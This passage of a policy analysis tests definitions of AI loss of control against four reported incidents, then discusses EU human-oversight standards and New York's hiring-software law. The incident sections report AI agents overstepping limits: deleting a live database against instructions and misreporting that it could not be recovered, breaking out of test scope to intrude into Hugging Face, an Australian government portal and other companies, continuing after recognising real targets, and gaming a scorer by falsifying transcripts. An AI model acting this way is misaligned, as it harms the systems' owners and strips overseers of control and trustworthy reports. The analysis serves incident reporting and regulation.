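A failure can be more informative than a pass, because one clear case proves that a behaviour is possible under the test conditions. But one case doesn't show how often the behaviour would occur elsewhere, or why it happened. If a developer fixes the failure by changing one instruction, the fix may work only in the original situation, so the developer should test the new instruction in others.

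Even a perfect result on all eight properties would not rule out passive loss of control. To check for it, a regulator would have to examine the organisations that use the model.

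## Was control lost? The definitions applied to real incidents

Four incidents in 2025 and 2026 would all count as loss of control under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, but none would count under California's law or the International AI Safety Report's definition. People mostly agree on what happened in each case. The classifications differ because the definitions have different criteria for recovery, harm and whose control matters.

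### The four incidents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing, but it deleted his live database and then wrongly told him he couldn't recover the data, which he later restored. This is the only one of the four incidents that happened in ordinary use, as the other three happened while AI companies were testing their own models.

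In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet. OpenAI later reported that agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained full access to at least one server, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

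Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a Redwood Research researcher while working at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks, and they attacked mainly to find clues about how to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

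A month earlier, another OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, refused it some information. In a notice to the government, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI said that the agent had run commands on the server, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The incident could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

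After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were playing "capture the flag", a hacking exercise in which the player looks for a hidden piece of data. The prompt said they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the connection open.

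The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs its reasoning eventually recognised that the company's systems were real, but it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. Its reasoning considered whether this was a real attack and rejected the idea, partly because the systems' clocks said 2026.
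- An internal test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

### What people called them

The companies and governments involved used many labels for these events, but "loss of control" was not among the main ones. OpenAI (2026) first called the Hugging Face attack a "security incident during model evaluation". A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". According to CyberScoop's news report *OpenAI*, the company had concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

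Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that surrounds a model and runs it. Fortune (2026) wrote that the models "broke out" of the test environment, which fits poorly with Anthropic's account of an open connection. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the incidents to a malfunction caused by misconfiguration. That summary isn't an official OECD view.

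Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the Australian Prime Minister's office blamed "a rogue AI agent". In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". These descriptions are compatible because "rogue" refers to the agent's conduct and "minor" to the damage. A definition that considers only conduct or only damage will match only one of them.

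Researchers' counts also depend on what they count. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, June 2026) reported that nobody had yet confirmed a real-world loss of control. It also cited an observatory that had documented hundreds of incidents of worrying AI behaviour, and described an Amazon Web Services coding agent that deleted and rebuilt a live system to fix a routine bug, causing a 13-hour outage.

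### The verdicts

The two verdicts in the table that name Stix and colleagues come from the Playbook. All the others are inferences from the wording of each definition and the facts above.

| Definition | Deleted database | Attack on Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes on a literal reading, though the Code probably wasn't meant to cover it (Stix and colleagues) | Probably yes, because OpenAI couldn't reliably direct the agents | Arguable | Doubtful, because the models mostly did what the prompt asked |
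| International AI Safety Report | No | No, though nobody had a clear view of the way back at the time | No | No |
| California's SB 53, loss of control | No | No | No | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes, contrary to instructions | Yes, on several grounds | Yes, beyond the intended scope | Yes, beyond the intended scope |
| The Playbook | Deviation (Stix and colleagues) | Deviation by cost | Deviation | Deviation |
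| *Reframing AI Loss of Control* | Yes, for Lemkin | Yes, for OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes, for OpenAI and the Australian government | Yes, for Anthropic and the three organisations |

The definitions in the bill and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* give the same result in all four cases, but for different reasons. The bill's test is whether a system departed from its instructions or intended scope, while the paper's test is whether people reliably achieved their goals.

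### Whether anyone could regain control

The International AI Safety Report counts an incident as loss of control only when there is no clear path to regaining control. People regained control in all four cases, so the answer is "no" throughout that row. The attack on Hugging Face comes closest to a "yes", because for several days nobody who could have stopped the agents knew about their actions.

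There was a way to regain control, but each company knew only part of it. OpenAI could have ended the attack by stopping its tests, but it didn't connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July. Hugging Face noticed the attack and could block the agents' access, but it couldn't switch them off. It still didn't know which model the agents ran on when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July.

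People were also only partly responsible for ending the attack. METR found that many of the agents' runs, including those of all the central coordinators it had identified, had ended by the morning of 12 July, the day before Hugging Face cut off the remaining access. A large share of those runs stopped at the same moment, and METR doesn't know why.

Stopping those agents would not have restored OpenAI's control over its own network either. On 19 July a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the service that supplied software. OpenAI's staff reported all the workloads of the main model family shut down by 23 July, but they found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

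OpenAI's staff also missed chances to step in earlier. In May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June staff traced suspicious network activity to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they took the software service offline after finding that agents had taken it over, and they fixed some of the weaknesses. The tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

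The Code of Practice covers humans losing the "ability" to direct or shut down a model. OpenAI's staff were still able to stop the test in June but chose not to, so on a narrow reading they hadn't lost control at that point. But leaving that ability unused is at least a step towards passive loss of control.

The other cases took even longer to come to light.

| | Attack on Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's tests |
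|---|---|---|---|
| When the agents acted | 8–13 July 2026 | 19 June 2026 | Between April and July 2026 |
| When the developer recognised it | 20 July | By 12 August | 24 July |
| When the victims learned of it | By 13 July, from Hugging Face's own monitoring | 11 September, from OpenAI's email | From 27 July, when Anthropic began notifying them |

In the Medicare case, the agent had stopped long before anyone noticed the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the government might never have discovered it without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. If "regaining control" means only that the agent is no longer acting, control returned in June, but if the government must also have secured its server, control did not return until September, when staff took the portal offline.

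### Whether somebody has to be hurt

California's loss-of-control item requires death or bodily injury, so none of the four cases qualifies. That would be true even if the agents had deleted everything on Hugging Face's servers.

A harm requirement also makes the verdict depend on luck. Mythos 5's package was publicly available for about an hour before the software registry's security systems removed it. One of the 15 systems that ran it belonged to a security company whose scanner was checking new packages. If another had controlled hospital equipment and a patient had died, the incident would have met California's injury requirement, even though the model would have behaved the same way.

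The known costs also fall far short of the Playbook's threshold of about $1.4 billion. Nobody has published a total cost for the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day on having AI models search its records for incidents of this kind. At that rate, the spending would take more than seven years to reach the threshold. It also isn't obvious that the cost of a company's own investigation should count as harm.

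By cost, then, the attack is a Deviation, the Playbook's lowest class. But Stix and colleagues describe Deviations as relatively easy to contain, and this attack was hard to contain. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, and OpenAI had to rebuild much of the affected system. The attack's severity, measured by cost, was low for how persistent it was, so it fits neither a Deviation nor the next class up very well.

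### Whose control counts

Hugging Face lost control of its own servers, but not of OpenAI's agents, which it had never controlled. The Code of Practice concerns control of a model, so the first question under it is whether the developer lost control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* uses a broader definition, under which Hugging Face's loss also counts because the company tried to keep its systems private and failed.

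The same question arises between a user and a provider. Lemkin couldn't get the coding agent to follow his instruction, but Replit could presumably have shut the agent down. The International AI Safety Report counts only systems outside "anyone's control", so that ability alone would exclude the case, even if Lemkin had lost his data for good.

Anthropic's incidents raise a further difficulty, because control can be judged against what people told a system to do or what they intended. The company's prompt told the models to find the flag and set no limits on where to look, so the models largely did as they were told. But Anthropic intended them to stay inside a simulation, and they didn't. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers both instructions and intended scope, whereas the word "direct" in the Code could mean either.

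In the deleted database case, by contrast, the harm was small and reversible, but Replit's agent disobeyed an explicit instruction. A regulator looking for disobedience would worry more about that agent than about Opus 4.7, even though Opus 4.7 took a real company's data and carried on after recognising that its target was real.

"Reliably" is the hardest word in the Code to apply, because the Code doesn't specify which failure rate matters. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age. But its review covered billions of runs. If 2,000 runs in two billion had gone wrong, the failure rate would be one in a million, which most engineers would call reliable. But METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the unauthorised message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face, and found that more than 90% quickly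 joined in. On these figures, OpenAI's direction was very reliable across all its runs but very unreliable in the conditions that led to the attack.

### Whether anyone had to report

California's duty to report a loss of control did not apply to any of these cases, because nobody was hurt (and the law wasn't yet in force when Replit's agent deleted the database). It is less clear whether the law's separate item on deception covers the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. In the cases METR saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not people.

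A California regulator would have to decide whether tricking a developer's scorer amounts to deceiving the developer. The item excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, but that exclusion might not apply because OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. The regulator would still have to find that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Because of the public-records exemption, outsiders may never learn whether OpenAI filed a report.

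The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents", a term it defines separately and largely in terms of harm. The European Commission does not appear to have said publicly whether any of these cases met that definition. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement as a victim.

A briefing for Australia's responsible minister stated that the Medicare breach had no regulatory implications. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a republished news story, reports that the agent broke no current law and that the federal police hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. This is a little surprising, since ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* points out that Australian law prohibits computer intrusion. The reason may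 be that it is difficult to apply a criminal law to an intrusion that no person intended.

The government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the case in November 2026. One is to consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". The recommendation creates no duty yet and has no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). If Australia adopted that wording, a developer would have to report another breach like the Medicare one, and would not first need to decide whether anyone had lost control.

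### What an incident report should record

Someone applying any of these definitions to a new incident would need more than a description of the damage. The four cases suggest that a report should include the following:

- The instructions the system received, and any limits that its operators intended but didn't write down. Without both, a reader can't distinguish disobedience from a badly configured test.
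- Who could stop the system at each stage, what they knew and what they decided. OpenAI's record of the decision on 27 June is valuable for this reason.
- The times at which the behaviour began, somebody noticed it, the system stopped acting and the harm stopped.
- What ended the behaviour. A stop command that the system obeyed is better evidence of control than a run that happened to end, or a server that somebody unplugged.
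- The harm to each person or organisation, with its cost where possible, and any greater harm that chance prevented.
- Anything the system left behind, such as stolen credentials, copies of itself or new accounts.
- How often the system behaved this way, both across all comparable runs and in the conditions that set off the incident.
- Which logs are missing or could be false, and who chose what the investigators saw.

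The last item matters because developers hold most of the evidence. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from logs, as Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company as saying. But it couldn't see the agents' instructions or reasoning in OpenAI's records. METR saw about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI set the dates it could investigate and could remove non-public information from its report. METR couldn't question the main model involved, and it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. (It says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes this.)

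METR's remit also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Its report is good evidence on why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but it can't settle whether OpenAI could have stopped them sooner. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators of future incidents to examine which safeguards were active, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

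Victims need to be notified before the investigation is finished. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach by 12 August and attributed the four-week delay in notifying the government to "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon later told the Australian inquiry that it is better to notify people with partial information. A developer could send a first report within days, covering who is affected, what the system could access and whether it is still running. The instructions, failure rates and causes could follow once investigators have checked them.

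## What happens when the law adopts a technical definition

The same incident can be a loss of control under one definition and not under another, so whoever writes the legal definition largely decides who has which legal duties, and to whom. In the EU, private standards bodies do much of the work of defining human oversight. In New York City, an agency defined which hiring software a law on bias audits covers, and employers could then decide for themselves that their software was exempt. A technical definition probably does the least damage when people can still challenge it based on the law's purpose.

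### From Article 14 to a standard

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally contained only "essential requirements", leaving the technical details to harmonised standards. The AI Act follows this model. Article 14 reaches a supplier's engineers in five steps:

1. The European Commission requests a standard. It made its first request for the AI Act in 2023 and replaced it in 2025. Human oversight is one of ten subjects.
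2. A committee writes a draft. CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, set up a joint committee on AI called JTC 21 in June 2021. Experts join through their national body. Commission officials attend and advise, but they don't draft or vote.
3. The national bodies publish the draft for comment and normally vote on the final text.
4. The Commission checks the standard against the Act. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
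5. Authorities must then presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements it covers.

This last step is called the presumption of conformity. As the European Commission explains, it shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to show that a system does not comply. Suppliers may ignore the standard, but then they have to show by other means that their system complies.

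In the invented benefits office, the presumption would help the company that supplied the software. It wouldn't cover the office's separate duty to assign competent people and support them, so the office couldn't use the supplier's compliance to justify giving its officer only three minutes per file.

The European Commission reviews draft standards against a checklist, which it described in a reply to the EU's Ombudsman in February 2026. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, have reproducible tests, and avoid interpreting the law. A standard for the strength of a lift cable can probably meet all three requirements, but a standard for human oversight can't easily meet them. A test of whether oversight is "effective" needs a pass mark, and choosing one means interpreting the word "effective". If the standard contains no pass mark, each supplier has to choose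 its own.

The checklist also says that requirements should concern the product, not a business's competence or resources. This makes sense for product law, but some of the conditions that seem to matter most for catching errors, such as relaxed targets, depend on the office that uses the product.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) expected the standard to be more flexible than a pass mark. Its *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* says the standard should set out how providers select, implement and test oversight measures, with verifiable outcomes and criteria for testing whether the measures work. The JRC doubted that a standard could prescribe measures for every system. If JTC 21 follows this advice, a provider will probably have to test its oversight measures and document the results, but may still decide how many missed errors are acceptable.

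### The state of the drafts

Human oversight was first part of a broader draft that also covered logging and transparency. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) records that by March 2026 it was in a document numbered prEN 18229-3, which otherwise covered only transparency. That document now covers only human oversight.

| Document | What it is | State in late 2026 | Could it give a presumption of conformity? |
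|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-3 | Draft European standard on human oversight | German public enquiry closed on 7 October; no announced result | Yes, once the Commission cites it |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | International guidance on human oversight | Still in development in July | Not by itself, because it is guidance |
| EN 18286 | European standard on quality management | Cited in October | Yes, for quality management |

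The contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), published by DIN, the German standards body, gives some idea of the draft's approach. It divides oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. Some clauses cover how quickly people must react, overload, and cases where nobody could intervene in real time. Other clauses cover testing for automation bias and the functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output.

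Two laws can treat retrospective review very differently. The UK regulator's draft guidance doesn't count a review after the decision as involvement in making it, so a supplier might follow the European standard while its customers still make decisions that count as solely automated under data-protection law.

The standards are late. The Commission wanted them by April 2025, then moved the deadline to August 2026, according to the Council of the EU. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems partly to allow time for the standards, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC also adopted an exceptional procedure to speed up the work. If national bodies respond positively to a draft, they can skip the final vote, and the committee deals with the national bodies' comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate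 the Development of Standards*, 2025). If the human-oversight draft takes this route, an objection in September 2026 that it lacks a pass mark might not change the first edition.

The international guidance could still influence the European standard. According to Smith (2026) in *Two standards, one architecture*, the international standard for logging supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the Act. Dividing the work this way may be harder for oversight. The JRC warns that international AI standards tend to protect organisations' objectives, while the Act protects people.

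### Private bodies and public rights

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected to this arrangement in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They argued that standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights would do the real rule-making, that consumer groups and others without industry's resources would struggle to take part, and that the European Parliament would have no binding veto. They were discussing the first draft, but the final Act kept the basic arrangement.

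Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, took a similar complaint to the European Ombudsman in 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and claimed that large technology companies dominated the work. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September.

The EU's top court ruled in March 2024 that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards (Euronews, 2024), but it did not decide whether the public could also see minutes and lists of participants. Anjinho raised this open question in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, where she described the standards as part of EU law with a potential impact on fundamental rights. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make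 the development of AI standards more transparent.

The European Commission's best reply is that it has the final say. It can refuse to cite a standard, and it may restrict or withdraw a citation if the Parliament or a member state formally objects. But the Commission says it can't interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements, and a pass mark for oversight looks like technical content, even though it determines how many people lose money they are owed.

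The Commission also cites a committee questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is weak evidence against the claim that industry dominates. The figure combines four very different groups, and outsiders can't check it because the membership list omits professional affiliations. A headcount also doesn't measure influence. Drafting takes years, and a large company can pay somebody to attend every meeting more easily than a trade union can.

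In principle, anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. A German reader would have paid at least €105.20 for a copy of this draft, according to DIN. BSI, the British standards body, offers the draft for comment online, and its *AI trustworthiness framework* shows four comments.

Industry experts know things that legislators don't, such as how long an override takes to reach a database and what a safe state looks like in a particular product. It would therefore make sense to divide the work. A standards body could specify how to plant errors and count the ones reviewers catch, and a legislature or public regulator could decide how many errors reviewers may miss.

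### Hiring software in New York City

New York City adopted a narrow technical definition for its Local Law 144 of 2021, which covers certain software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. Employers who use this software must have an independent auditor check it for race and sex bias every year, and they must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The statute applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to turn "substantially assist" into something an employer could check. Under its rules, which it began to enforce in July 2023, a tool is covered in only three situations:

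- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer uses several criteria and gives the output more weight than any other.
- The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

The definition was strict because a broad reading of "assist" might cover any spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience, and small employers would then have to pay for audits of trivial tools. But the second situation produces strange results. If an employer gives an AI score 49% of the weight and a recruiter's rating 51%, the tool is exempt as long as the score never overrules anyone. If another employer gives the score 24% and each of four other criteria 19%, the tool is covered, even though the score has about half the weight it had for the first employer.

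Weight is also a poor measure of influence. Suppose the AI score counts for 40% and the recruiter's rating for 60%, both out of 100. The recruiter is cautious and rates everyone between 70 and 75, while the AI scores range from 20 to 90. The recruiter can change a candidate's total by at most 3 points (60% of 5), and the AI can change it by up to 28 (40% of 70). The AI largely decides the ranking, but it is exempt if judged by its weight alone. Most recruiters don't write down weights, so an inspector would have to guess how much a recruiter relied on the score.

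Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) studied the law's early effects in *Null Compliance*. They had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

These numbers don't measure how many employers broke the law. If an employer's audit can't be found, the employer might not use such software, might consider its software exempt, or might be ignoring its duties. It might also have posted the report where job seekers couldn't find it. Because employers decide whether their tools are covered, a missing report doesn't show whether an employer complied. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

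The published audits are also hard to interpret. Nearly all of them report impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. The tools may have been fair by this measure. But an employer with a bad result could have stopped using the tool, or decided after all that the law didn't cover it, and the public would never have seen the audit.

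The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the department's enforcement in December 2025. The department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors, reviewing the same companies, found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and most didn't reach the right place.

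The definition wasn't the only problem, because a department that waits for complaints will miss violations under almost any definition, particularly when candidates don't know that software has scored them. But the auditors' 17 cases were only "potential" violations, partly because of the same difficulty the students had. The city could remove much of that difficulty by requiring every employer that uses scoring software to say so publicly, and to give its reasons if it claims an exemption. An inspector would then have a list of claims to check.

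The UK may also be undercounting automated decisions. Only 1% of British businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" instead, and infers that fully automated decisions are rare because people remain involved. That may be true, but an organisation that overestimates its reviewers' influence would also describe its system as decision support.

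### Ordinary meaning and public expectations

Courts don't usually need a technical definition to apply a word. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the US Supreme Court decided whether imported tomatoes were vegetables, which were subject to duty, or fruit, which was exempt. The judges accepted that tomatoes are botanically fruit, but ruled that they were vegetables because people ordinarily call them that and eat them with dinner, not as dessert.

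*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) explains that lawyers interpreting EU law also start with the ordinary meaning, then consider the surrounding text and the law's purpose. The ordinary meaning of "human oversight" may not be much help, because the EU's language versions are equally authoritative and use different terms. Article 14 uses *menschliche Aufsicht* in German, which is close to "supervision", and *contrôle humain* in French, where *contrôle* can mean a check as well as control. To reconcile these terms, a court would probably rely heavily on the article's purpose of preventing or minimising risks.

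If a statute defines a word, courts normally follow the definition even where it departs from everyday speech. Most people would say that a score with 49% of the weight substantially assists a hiring decision, but a New York employer can rely on the city's rule unless a court finds it inconsistent with the statute.

Harmonised standards have a more limited effect. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder bought crushed stone for a Dublin youth centre, and the stone swelled and damaged the building. The EU's top court held that it could interpret harmonised standards because they are part of EU law. But it also held that the presumption attached to the standard for the stone didn't bind the Irish court in deciding whether the stone was of merchantable quality under the contract. By analogy, a benefits claimant could argue that nobody was meaningfully involved in a decision, even if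 the software met every clause of the oversight standard.

Surveys show that the public wants people involved in important decisions, but not how much involvement would be enough. In a survey the ICO cites, 91% of British adults were concerned that computers could make important decisions without human input. The Pew Research Center found in *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023) that 71% of Americans opposed letting AI make a final hiring decision and 7% favoured it. Opinion was more divided on letting AI review applications, which 41% opposed and 28% favoured.

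The gap between Pew's two questions suggests that many people care who makes the final decision. The officer in the benefits office makes it, at least formally. But the surveys didn't describe such a hurried reviewer, and respondents probably didn't imagine one.

In a better survey, respondents would read descriptions of several offices and judge whether a person was meaningfully involved in each. Researchers could vary the time per file, the officer's authority and the share of errors caught, and assign the descriptions at random. If the share of errors caught affected the answers much more than the time per file did, a regulator would have some evidence that a performance test fits what people mean. The regulator couldn't use the results to decide what claimants are owed, since a majority might be content with a process that treats a minority badly. But it could use them to avoid a definition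 that hardly anyone would recognise.

### Keeping a test tied to the law's purpose

A legislature can give a measurable test different legal effects. Suppose the law adopts the pass mark suggested earlier for the benefits office, which requires officers to catch at least half of the planted errors and overrule no more than 5% of correct recommendations.

| Legal effect | If the office passes | If the office fails | Failure it prevents | Failure it leaves |
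|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | It may still have broken the law | It has broken the law | An office with token review calls it oversight | Offices treat the minimum as their whole duty |
| Rebuttable presumption | Others must show that its oversight is inadequate | It must prove compliance in another way | An honest office can't tell whether it complies, or a flawed test has the last word | Nobody outside has the evidence to challenge a pass |
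| Safe harbour | Nobody can penalise it over its oversight | It must prove compliance in another way | An office is punished for relying on the official test | Offices exploit whatever the test misses |

The differences appear when a test misses something. Suppose officers catch exactly 50 of 100 planted errors and pass. A claimants' association then obtains the detailed results, which show that the officers caught only 4 of the 40 errors that affected people with irregular wages, compared with 46 of the other 60.

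If the test is only a minimum, passing it gives the office little protection, and the association can argue that the office still fails people with irregular wages. Under a rebuttable presumption, the office starts with an advantage, but the association has good evidence to rebut the presumption. Even allowing for chance, the catch rate for irregular wages is unlikely to be above about 24%. Under a safe harbour, the association loses, however strong its evidence, until somebody changes the test.

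A rebuttable presumption therefore seems the best choice for decisions about benefits, if people can get the evidence they need to rebut it. The EU's harmonised standards create this kind of presumption, but the authorities who would have to disprove conformity may never see how a supplier's reviewers performed. A law could require suppliers to give authorities their test results, broken down by group, as a condition of the presumption. Without that requirement, the presumption might work much like a safe harbour.

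Safe harbours are more reasonable where mistakes are small and easy to reverse, or where a regulator wants organisations to try a new test without fear of fines. A minimum suits clear abuses, such as approving a refusal in 1.2 seconds, which a regulator can judge inadequate without a detailed theory of oversight.

New York's rule has a different effect from all three because its definition determines whether the employer has any duties. The city could reverse the burden of proof there too, by presuming that the law covers any tool that scores candidates unless the employer shows that the score makes little difference to who gets the job. An employer using a harmless spreadsheet could still be exempt, but one whose AI largely decides the ranking would have to explain why a weight of 40% should exempt it.

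Whichever effect a legislature chooses, the test will become outdated as AI systems and the work of overseeing them change. Spain's AI agency says it will update its interim guideline on human oversight as the standards develop (AESIA, 2025). A fixed review date is stronger than a promise to update, especially if the law also specifies what happens if the review is missed. In that case, a safe harbour or presumption should lapse, so that the organisations that benefit from it have a reason to press for a new test. A minimum should stay in force until something replaces it, because otherwise an office could return to token review just by waiting.
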